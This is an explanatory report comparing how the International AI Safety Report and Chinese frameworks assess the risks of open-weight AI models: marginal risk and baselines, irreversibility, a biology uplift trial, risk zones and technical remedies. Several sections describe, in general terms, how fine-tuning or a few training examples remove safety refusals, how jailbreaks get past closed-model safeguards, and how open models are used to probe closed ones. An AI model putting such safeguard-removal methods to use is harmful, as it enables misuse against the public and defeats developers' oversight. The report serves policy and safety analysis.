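# Risks of open-weight AI models in Chinese frontier assessments and in the International AI Safety Report

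## What open weights are and how their risk is judged

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, alter and run it. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen models), Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) release some of their best models this way. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models openly. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, a public repository where developers post models.

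Publishing a model's weights spreads a useful tool along with any dangerous abilities it has. Chinese research bodies, a Chinese standards committee and an international panel of scientists have all written about this risk. They use only some of the same terms, and readers can easily mistake a difference in counting methods for a difference in findings.

### Weights and "open source"

A language model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions are good, so they hold almost everything the model has learned. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B is named for its 235 billion weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026; hereafter "the Report") puts the cost of developing a leading model at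 hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights, by contrast, costs about as much as copying any other very large file.

In software, "open source" means that the source code is public under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. By analogy, an open-source AI model would come with its training code and data, which developers seldom publish. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without them. Licences also vary. Meta attaches restrictive terms to Llama, while DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, both standard software licences that permit nearly everything. Despite its permissive licence, R1 is an open-weight model and not an open-source one in the full sense.

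Chinese documents mostly use 开源 (*kaiyuan*, "open source") both for downloadable weights and for code libraries and the communities around them, so only the context shows which is meant. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, used the term in the title of its 2024 report, 基础模型的负责任开源 ("Responsible Open Sourcing of Foundation Models"). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote in English with Z.ai and dated November 2026, explains that most models people call open source are only open-weight. The weights matter most for misuse, because anyone who has them can adapt the model to a new purpose without the data or the training code.

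### What a developer gives up by publishing

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers build some into the model, mainly by training it to refuse harmful requests, and providers run others outside it. Users of a closed model send each request to the provider's computers, so the provider can filter requests and answers, look for patterns of abuse, suspend accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once, or take the model offline.

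A provider can monitor and block requests only when they pass through its systems. When a user runs downloaded weights on their own machine, the developer cannot see or block what they do, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Labels that mark text or images as machine-made are also lost, since a provider normally adds them when the model produces its answer. Companies that rent out computing power to run open models know which models their customers use, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers could arrange some monitoring with them, though this would not cover models run on private machines.

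The refusals trained into a model are part of its weights, so they are included when someone downloads it. But further training can remove them, and even well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident while adapting a model to harmless work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without the refusals appeared after OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Some people can misuse a model without the skill to modify it, because a capable team can remove the refusals and republish the model for ordinary users to download, as Tse and colleagues describe.

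Two factors narrow the difference in risk between open and closed models. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which for now limits the most demanding kinds of misuse to well-resourced groups. The safeguards on closed models can also fail, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without examining how well its safeguards work.

### Irreversibility

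A release of weights is irreversible in that nobody can recall the copies others have already made. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. "Irreversible" here describes only the model's availability, not whether anyone comes to harm or whether the harm can be repaired.

A developer can publish private weights later, but it can't withdraw them once they are published. A safety assessment made on the day of release therefore has to hold for as long as copies circulate, even as other people build better tools around the model and find better ways to adapt it. Defences also improve during that time. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says open release creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" where the model has dangerous capabilities. It adds that the capability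 lag, the time an open model takes to match a closed one, gives defenders a chance to prepare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that every country has an interest in how every other country's developers handle misuse, because copies cross borders and no one can retrieve them.

### Marginal risk

Irreversibility would matter little if a new model let people do nothing they could not do already. Marginal risk is the measure of that. Bengio and colleagues define it as the extent to which releasing a model "counterfactually increases risk beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies". In symbols, if R(B) is the expected harm in a world with a set of tools B, and m is the new model, then

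marginal risk of m = R(B with m added) − R(B).

B is the baseline. Nothing in the formula says what belongs in it.

The idea of judging open models by the risk they add entered the debate after Meta had released Llama 2 and a 2023 American executive order had told the Department of Commerce to report on models with widely available weights. Researchers were also publishing warnings about AI-assisted bioweapons, fraud and disinformation. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting held by Columbia University, credits a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others with asking people to think about risk relative to closed models or older technologies. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues turned that request into a procedure. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then describes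 the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

A dispute about biology shows why risk assessments need a baseline. One group of researchers had found that open language models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens. Others replied that the same information was on the internet. Both were right, but without a fixed baseline for comparison, they could not settle whether the models added risk.

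Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete. They added that these studies were insufficient on their own to show an increased risk, though not necessarily wrong. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models could be tuned to a particular person and plausible defences looked weak.

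The first of those verdicts is now dated. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, in two closed models. The procedure has lasted better than the verdict, though its designers acknowledged that it offers no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of openness and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

### How the baseline changes the answer

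An invented example shows how much depends on B. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a kind of online fraud that is beyond their skill. Of these, 20 succeed with ordinary internet searches and 50 succeed with the best open-weight model already in circulation. With the best closed model, 80 would succeed if it answered every request. Only 30 do, because the provider refuses some requests and closes suspicious accounts. A developer now proposes to publish weights with which 60 would succeed.

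| Baseline | Successes under the baseline | Successes with the new model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Best existing open model | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Best closed model, safeguards working | 30 | 60 | +30 |
| Best closed model, safeguards off | 80 | 60 | −20 |

Depending on the comparison, the new model triples fraud, increases it by a fifth, doubles it, or looks weaker than what is already available. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but a regulator who tolerated up to 15 extra successful frauds a year would block the release on the first and third comparisons and allow it on the other two.

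A strict reading of the definition favours +10. The fraudsters already have the internet, the closed model and the older open model, and they will use whichever works best, which gives 50 successes without the release. The internet-only row shows how much difference the new model makes to somebody who has no AI at all, and many risk analysts start from that baseline. For instance, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each risk without language models, using historical frequencies and case studies, and then adds the models' contribution. The bottom row compares abilities, not risks. It can mislead because a benchmark score below that of the best closed model can sound reassuring, even though the closed model has safeguards and the open one will not have them.

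Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately trained the model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on one test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same. Compared with other open models, then, the release added little risk. But the best models on that test, including open ones, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts, which a comparison among models does not show. Özcan and colleagues call the baseline for such comparisons a "moving target".

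Comparing each new model with the latest open models lets risk accumulate across releases. Suppose, in the fraud example, that three earlier open models raised the number of successful frauds from 20 to 30, then 40, then 50, and the new model raises it to 60. Each developer compares its model with the best open model available at the time, finds 10 extra successes, and stays within the limit of 15. After four releases, successful frauds have tripled and nobody has broken the rule. If each release may add up to *d*, then *n* releases may add up to *n* × *d*, so the rule doesn't limit the total. No authority can withdraw the first model to offset the risk added by the fourth. Competition makes the problem worse, because two developers with equally able models, each sure that the other will publish, can both calculate a marginal risk of zero.

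Measuring each release against a baseline frozen at some past date would capture risk that accumulates across releases. But it would also mean holding the latest developer responsible for harm that earlier releases made possible, and it could block a release that changes almost nothing. Tse and colleagues opt instead for a periodic review of whether the cumulative trend has moved the point at which a release becomes too risky.

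### A trial with 153 novices

Few real figures exist for even the simplest row of such a table. The best public attempt in biology is an uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with and without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on their own on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

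Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, nor was the difference on any single task. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, which was just short of significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

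The finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants finished that the experiment had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data make it unlikely that AI multiplied novices' success on a typical task by much more than 2.5, but they are consistent with a modest benefit or none.

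The trial bears on open weights only indirectly. All the models were closed, but their providers had switched off the safety classifiers (the filters that catch dangerous exchanges), which makes them a fair stand-in for an open model of equal ability. Nobody had trained a model further for the purpose, as a determined group with downloaded weights could, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case. The baseline was the internet alone, so the trial did not measure how much a new open model would add for novices who already had an older one. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and today's best systems are far more capable.

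### The bodies compared, and a test for their disagreements

The Report is a scientific synthesis chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. It has no legal force and makes no specific policy recommendations. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise without regulatory powers. The framework sets "yellow lines" (early warnings) and "red lines" (intolerable outcomes), and binds only developers that adopt it. China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, but its AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0 of September 2026, is guidance and not law. DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou, and any conditions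 it sets for releasing weights are its own commitments. China has had binding rules on generative AI services since 2023. Özcan and colleagues note that these rules cover both open and closed models and deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

These bodies are more closely connected than a comparison of Chinese and international views might suggest. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Stephen Casper are both writers of the Report, and both commented on the framework by Tse and colleagues, which cites the Report throughout. Agreement between the framework and the Report is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

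Where the documents seem to differ, three questions help to sort the difference:

1. Do they report different measurements of the same thing?
2. Do they use different baselines or thresholds?
3. Do they recommend different action?

Only a yes to the first question shows, by itself, that two bodies disagree about the evidence. In the fraud example, both might accept every number in the table, yet one could report 40 extra successes and the other 10. Both might report 10, but one could tolerate up to 15 and the other only 5. They might also agree on the count and the limit but ask for different measures, such as a gradual release or a licence.

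The second question needs care because a threshold can depend on a factual belief. Tse and colleagues would count an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one because they expect more people to be able to modify the open model and fewer to be in a position to stop those who do. Someone who rejected the lower threshold might dispute that expectation or might be willing to accept more risk.

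Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction, among the risks that open release makes worse. They found no substantial evidence that open release aggravates this risk compared with closed release, and they intend to add it if such evidence appears. Its omission does not mean they concluded that open weights have no bearing on loss of control.

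## What the International AI Safety Report says about open weights

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 asked for a recurring scientific review of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), added a section on open-weight models. Two short updates followed late in 2025. The first covered new capabilities and their risks. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November and reviewed safeguards and risk management. The latest full edition, published by Bengio and colleagues in February 2026, moved open weights from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing them.

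The February edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so it covers none of the models released in 2026. Its section on open weights doesn't use a formal confidence scale like the United Nations climate panel's, so readers have to judge the level of confidence from the wording.

The report's argument rests on four claims. First, anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Second, the developer cannot monitor how the model is used after release, and investigators struggle to trace that use. Third, nobody can recall the copies. Fourth, the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. The first three claims are true of any open model, even one too weak to cause harm. They become a serious safety problem when the lag is short, because a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model is then likely to appear soon in an open one.

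### Safeguards are easier to remove

Bengio and colleagues write that a malicious user can train an open-weight model further on a harmful task, delete the parts of the code that block harmful uses, or reverse the training that taught the model to refuse. They write that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open models and cite nine technical papers, including Volkov's *Badllama 3: Removing Safety Finetuning from Llama 3 in Minutes*. Elsewhere in the section they cite Xie, Song and Luo, whose attack needs only ten harmless-looking training examples.

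One of the nine papers is about a closed model. Zhan and colleagues removed the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4 by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In their table of release options, Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5 as a model that customers can fine-tune without holding its weights. Fine-tuning can therefore remove refusals from closed models too, but a closed provider can still inspect the training examples, refuse the job and shut down the altered model.

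Safeguards on closed models can also fail without any retraining. In the November update, Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. One study collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers. Success rates have been falling, but by these numbers the difference between open and closed models is one of degree. An attacker has to keep finding new tricks against a closed model, but has to remove an open model's refusals only once.

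Open models can also help people attack closed ones. Attackers can probe an open model for weaknesses with nobody watching, then try what they find on similar closed models.

The strongest evidence of actual harm concerns image generators. Bengio and colleagues report in the November update that modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Bengio had already linked the open release of generators such as Stable Diffusion to a significant rise in such material and in non-consensual intimate images.

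Biological AI tools are often released without safeguards. Many are specialised models that learn from protein or genome data, and most are open-weight. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguard. They also cite Webster and colleagues, who judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, a rating that partly reflects how easy the tools are to obtain. Of that 23%, 61.5% were fully open source, which is about one in seven of the highest-performing tools. These tools are not chatbots, and the percentages don't apply to DeepSeek's or Alibaba's language models.

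### Use is harder to watch and to trace

Providers of closed models can block known attackers and catch requests for malware. But Bengio and colleagues write that an attacker with a capable open model can work "entirely offline and outside any oversight".

Tracing AI-generated content is a separate problem because it starts after the harm. Developers can hide a watermark in AI-generated text, images or audio, but skilled users can remove it, especially when they run the model themselves. In January 2025, Bengio concluded that governments cannot enforce a watermarking rule on open language models because nobody has a watermark that users cannot remove.

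Developers can also place a distinctive pattern in a model's weights, and researchers are working on ways to infer whether one model descends from another. Either method could help an investigator identify which model an offender used, though not who the offender was. Some changes to a model defeat these methods, and Bengio and colleagues describe making the methods more durable as an open problem.

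The International AI Safety Report gives no figure for how much misuse happens offline, and one would be hard to produce. Much of its evidence on real attackers comes from AI companies describing abuse of their own services, which would miss a criminal running Qwen on a private machine. A low count of incidents involving open models is therefore only weak evidence that such misuse is rare, though it doesn't suggest that misuse is common either. The report's claim about monitoring follows from how downloaded models work, but nobody has measured the resulting harm.

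### Copies cannot be recalled

Bengio and colleagues use their firmest wording on irreversibility. Once weights are public, they write, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". In January 2025, Bengio had illustrated the point with Llama-3.1-405B, a leading open model at the time, which fits on a USB stick. Copies had reportedly leaked before Meta released it.

Bengio called removing a model from hosting sites a "sufficient" barrier to many casual wrongdoers, and a year later Bengio and colleagues called it a "significant" one. The only source they cite for this is the Hugging Face page for GPT-4chan, so the strength of the barrier is a matter of judgement. They add that companies that build an open model into their products inherit its flaws, including its vulnerabilities to attack.

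Keeping a model closed makes irreversible spread less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the weights can be stolen. In a box on security, Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen closed weights would bring risks similar to those of open weights, but from models that are on average more capable, and possibly with none of the precautions that a planned release allows. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

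### Less than a year behind

Of the four claims, only the one about the lag between open and closed models is based on a single overall measurement. The International AI Safety Report uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one scale and is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. To find the lag, one looks up when a closed model first reached the best open model's score.

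The text puts the gap at "less than one year", while the caption under the chart puts it at "approximately one year". In November, Bengio and colleagues had also written "less than a year", adding that the gap had shortened over time. These are all estimates from benchmark scores, so a difference of a month or two between them matters little.

Much of the evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from Chinese models. Bengio and colleagues call Chinese developers "particularly important providers" of open-weight models and report that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. In August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen was the highest-ranked open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Bengio and colleagues also mention Meta's continuing Llama releases and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the company's first open weights since GPT-2 in 2019.

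In its open-weight section, the International AI Safety Report cites DeepSeek and Alibaba only as evidence of capability. The section includes no safety test of R1 or any Qwen model, and it does not suggest that Chinese open models carry a different kind of risk from American ones. Earlier, in a note added to the January 2025 edition after its writing period had ended, Bengio cited R1 as a sign that researchers were cutting the cost of systems that compute for longer before they answer.

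The index measures general ability, so the lag may be different in a particular field. This matters most for biology. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These safeguards included filters on users' questions and the model's answers, which work only while the provider runs the model. If open models trail by less than a year in biology too, open models with similar knowledge should have arrived during 2026 without such filters.

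An average over 39 benchmarks cannot establish that this condition holds. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss stayed below its threshold for high capability even after deliberate training for misuse, and developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of an open model. British, American and independent evaluators have since tested individual Chinese models, and those tests are a better guide to what the models can do than the benchmark average.

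### Marginal risk and its baseline

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk. The February 2026 edition called this "one approach" and warned that it is complex in practice. It does not explain the weaker wording, which may mean little. But its reason for caution is substantial, because calculating marginal risk requires predicting how a model will affect the world after release, and those effects depend on who uses it and how.

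The baseline changed slightly, from "existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies" in the 2025 edition to "existing models or other technologies" in the 2026 edition. The new wording more clearly includes open models already in circulation, and a new release looks less risky against that wider baseline. Neither edition specifies which existing models an assessor should choose, or whether to count a closed model with its safeguards working. As the fraud example in the previous section showed, those choices can make a large increase in risk look like a decrease.

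The studies they cite on biology use a narrower baseline, the internet without AI. Bengio cites early work in which people with chatbots from 2023 found information relevant to biological weapons about as successfully as people with internet access alone. A year later, Bengio and colleagues add a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help beyond what the internet offers on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. They describe the overall evidence of real-world help as mixed. The trial with 153 novices by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant effect, came out too late for them to include.

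Like that trial, the studies in both editions do not show how much risk an open release adds when AI is already available. Bengio acknowledged this in the list of challenges for policymakers: "Most current research does not evaluate the marginal risk of open models." The evidence on abusive images comes closer to meeting the definition, because it concerns a rise that followed the open release of particular generators.

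Both editions warn that small increases in risk can accumulate. Bengio compared this to the frog that stays in slowly heating water, and proposed that companies or regulators first fix a stable level of tolerable risk, which amounts to a ceiling on the total. In the fraud example, four releases raised the number of successful frauds from 20 to 60 in steps of 10. Each step was within the limit of 15, but a ceiling of 45 would have stopped the third release. Bengio noted that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve.

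In 2026 Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning but leave the ceiling out of the open-weight section. They write that small increases in risk can add up to a large one "even if the marginal risk associated with each release appears acceptable", and cite *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, a workshop paper by Alaga and Chen. The arithmetic is sound, but they give no example of real releases whose risks have accumulated in this way, and how fast the total is rising remains unknown. A ceiling would need a way to check, before a release, whether the risk a developer has accepted is in fact acceptable, and they acknowledge in their chapter on risk management that no established mechanism for this exists.

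### The benefits of openness

The International AI Safety Report devotes a full subsection to the benefits of open weights. They let people who cannot afford to train a leading model study one, adapt it and build on it. One of the report's sources describes a model adapted to Irish, a language with too few speakers to attract much commercial effort. Other developers tune open models for legal drafting or medical notes. Users can also run a model on their own machines to keep sensitive data from outside companies. Any release that lets a hospital keep its records private in this way also lets criminals hide their requests.

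Openness also helps safety research because more people can test an open model, find its faults and suggest fixes. Bengio and colleagues say this makes it more likely that someone will discover a harmful flaw, "though this is not guaranteed". The benefit grows when developers also publish training data, code and evaluation tools.

Access matters particularly to countries without large AI companies. The International AI Safety Report calls open weights "critical" for letting most of the world take part in AI development. In a foreword to the same edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes "responsible openness" as essential for his country and the Global South. A foreword expresses only its signatory's views, but this one shows that a government sponsoring the Report has a stake in open models.

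The January 2025 edition covers competition in the most detail. It reports that an investment of about €1 billion in open-source software in the European Union in 2018 produced an estimated €65–95 billion in economic impact, and suggests that open-weight AI might have a similar effect. The comparison is loose because open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it and open weights do not.

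Bengio expects open weights to help small firms that build applications, but their effect on competition among the companies that train the models is uncertain. Openness may not weaken the largest companies, because a company whose model becomes the industry standard can use outsiders' improvements in its own products and hire people who already know its technology. The 2026 edition was deliberately narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI and has no separate section on market concentration.

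Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", though this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. They do not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks for more capable models. The open-weight section does not quantify the benefits, so readers cannot calculate whether they exceed the risks. In 2025, Bengio told policymakers to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks, and expected different governments to reach different answers.

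### Technical remedies

A developer who wants to publish weights has several ways to make the model safer first. Bengio and colleagues assess the following across the three documents:

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The developer removes dangerous material before training, so the model does not learn it | Filters are costly and make mistakes, and they can remove useful knowledge |
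| Unlearning | Extra training suppresses knowledge the model already has | Further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo it |
| Editing internal concepts | Researchers suppress the model's internal representation of an idea such as violence | Users with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse the change |
| Tamper-resistant weights | The model performs worse if someone alters it | Early methods reduced efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks |
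| Retrieval models | The developer separates safe from unsafe abilities and publishes only the safe part | The models are rigid and need access to source data |
| Staged release | Progressively larger groups test the model before everyone can download it | It can reveal faults in time but gives no protection after full publication |

Filtering the training data looks the most promising because it keeps dangerous information out of the model. A model trained to refuse still contains that information, and an attacker only has to undo the refusal training. If the data was filtered, the attacker has to find the information and train the model on it. The International AI Safety Report says that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, but it does not specify what the factor of ten measures. Training on fewer than 100 examples can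 undo some of those later defences, so a tenfold improvement might still not stop a well-funded group.

Filtering also works better on broad fields of knowledge, such as biological threats, than on narrow behaviours. In November, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it may do more to prevent complex harms, such as help with weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. Cyberattacks are harder to address this way because attackers want much the same coding skill that makes a model valuable, so filtering it out would remove most of the model's value. A laboratory could therefore publish a model with little knowledge of pathogens that is still very useful to hackers.

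Filtering training data is also hard in practice because the datasets are enormous and multilingual, and whether a document is harmful can depend on its context. A filter may miss dangerous text in one language and discard harmless text in another.

The November update concluded that protections for open models "remain immature". In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues noted that major developers, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, had begun to use some of them. But they listed the protections' real-world effectiveness as a key gap in the evidence, and wrote of "fundamental limitations" on how thoroughly an open-weight model can be safeguarded. They also considered measures that leave the model unchanged. Developers can give outside auditors full access before release, hosting sites can ban versions altered for harm, and companies that build applications can set up incident reporting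 and response. They added that it remains unclear who should be responsible for harm when someone other than the original developer has modified the model.

### No release policy to compare with China's

Bengio and colleagues repeat the Report's rule against policy recommendations in their chapter on risk management, which only describes what companies and governments do. They raise but do not answer the question of whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as stricter testing, or be exempt from rules such as regulatory reporting. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, could give readers a different impression.

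Bengio and colleagues come close to making a policy recommendation when they write that, to avoid catastrophic harm, "developers of open-weight models should not release models without evaluating ...". They want developers to use the tests already common for closed models and to add others, because attackers can retrain an open model. This advice is about developers' procedures. It doesn't set a level of risk at which they should withhold the weights, and it includes no recommendations for governments.

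The Report therefore has no policy on releasing weights, so there is nothing to compare with a Chinese rule or threshold. Its factual claims can still conflict with a policy. For example, a government might rely on permanent watermarks in open language models, which Bengio considers technically infeasible.

China nominated a member of the expert advisory panel for both full editions. Its 2025 nominee was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the 2026 edition also lists a Y. Zeng as an author. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations nominated panel members for 2026, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 29 do not include the United States, which had a nominee from its Department of Commerce in 2025.

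Two other Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers on both editions, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group for both. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the Report does not necessarily represent the views of any government, including China's. Chinese developers had a smaller role. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among the industry reviewers in 2025. The 2026 industry reviewers include Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face but no Chinese company.

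## Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and model evaluations

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, ties decisions to levels of risk, whereas the International AI Safety Report specifies no level of risk at which a developer should keep a model's weights private. Version 1.0 of the framework was released in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described the framework it had co-written as China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose AI. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026, and its companion, the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues, came out in November.

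The laboratory also tested 18 models in July 2025 and 13 more by February 2026. These tests came before the detailed rules for open weights. They are informative about what open models can do, but much less so about what a hostile user could get a downloaded copy to do.

Developers are free to ignore the framework. When version 1.0 came out, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* pointed out that no Chinese company that had signed the Seoul commitments, a set of international safety pledges, had fulfilled them. Z.ai has since helped write the companion, but that does not oblige it to follow the framework.

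### From a threat to a zone

AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts risks into four domains by their source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, loss of control from a model's tendency to undermine human control, accidents from operating errors or a model's misjudgement, and systemic risks from a mismatch between AI and existing institutions. Publishing a model's weights most directly affects the risk of misuse.

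An analyst then describes each threat by its deployment environment (where the model runs and under what controls), its threat source (whoever or whatever could set off the harm), and its enabling capability (the abilities that make the harm possible). Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first technical report, combines the three to identify red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes.

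For cyberattacks, the laboratory describes three environments. In the first, criminals work from anonymous rented servers. In the second, attackers control a network of more than 50 hijacked machines in different places. In the third, a state runs a secret operation on air-gapped servers, which have no internet connection, and draws on a private store of unknown software flaws. Air-gapped servers cannot send requests to a closed model's provider, so the state would need open weights, stolen weights or a model it built itself.

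The lines divide models into three zones. A green-zone model can be deployed routinely with continuous monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until the risk falls. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab applied these zones to both open and closed models. Even the green zone's monitoring requirement is a problem for open models, because a developer cannot continuously monitor copies that run on other people's computers.

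### How the rules change for open weights

Tse and colleagues write that many procedures in version 2.0 assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. The problem is worst in the yellow zone, where version 2.0 relies on three measures that stop working once the weights are public: identity checks for users, limits on the inputs and outputs of the provider's service, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model.

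The companion keeps version 2.0's red and yellow lines, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but changes how easily an open model reaches them. Tse and colleagues judge a closed model by what it can do as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, and an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training.

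Open-weight models also widen the range of people who could misuse a model. Ordinary users rely on ready-made methods for getting past refusals. Skilled developers can retrain a model cheaply on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build software agents around it, and a few actors have resources comparable to the original developer's. An open release makes the model available to all of these groups, whereas a closed provider can try to exclude some of them.

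The companion adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A release crosses a threshold when environment, threat source and capability together create more risk than the society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in one society but not in another. Tse and colleagues want one overall judgement rather than a separate test for each dimension.

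That is hard to apply to an open release. Tse and colleagues write of the resilience of "the receiving society at the time of release", but people in many countries can download an open-weight model. A developer might judge that China's banks and hospitals could withstand a new hacking tool, but the model would also reach countries whose hospitals could not. Under a cautious reading, developers would assess the least resilient country the model is likely to reach, which could rule out many releases.

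The zones lead to different decisions once the companion applies:

| Zone | As applied in July 2025 | For open weights, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, provided the risk stays acceptable even for versions altered to do harm |
| Yellow | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while the developer considers publishing |
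| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend or postpone release. If the weights are already out, hosts and other parties must respond |

The biggest change is in the yellow row. Developers can still release a closed yellow-zone model to the public under controls, but they have to keep some restriction on the weights of an open-weight one. In effect, only green-zone models can have their weights published without restriction.

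The difference would have mattered in July 2025, when Shanghai AI Lab placed most of the 18 models it evaluated in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Only five of the 18 were closed, so at least five of the ten or more yellow-zone models already had public weights. Under the companion's approach, a developer that got this result before release would have had to restrict access. Version 2.0 may set a different threshold for persuasion, so the comparison shows what the new rule would do but doesn't prove that those releases were mistakes.

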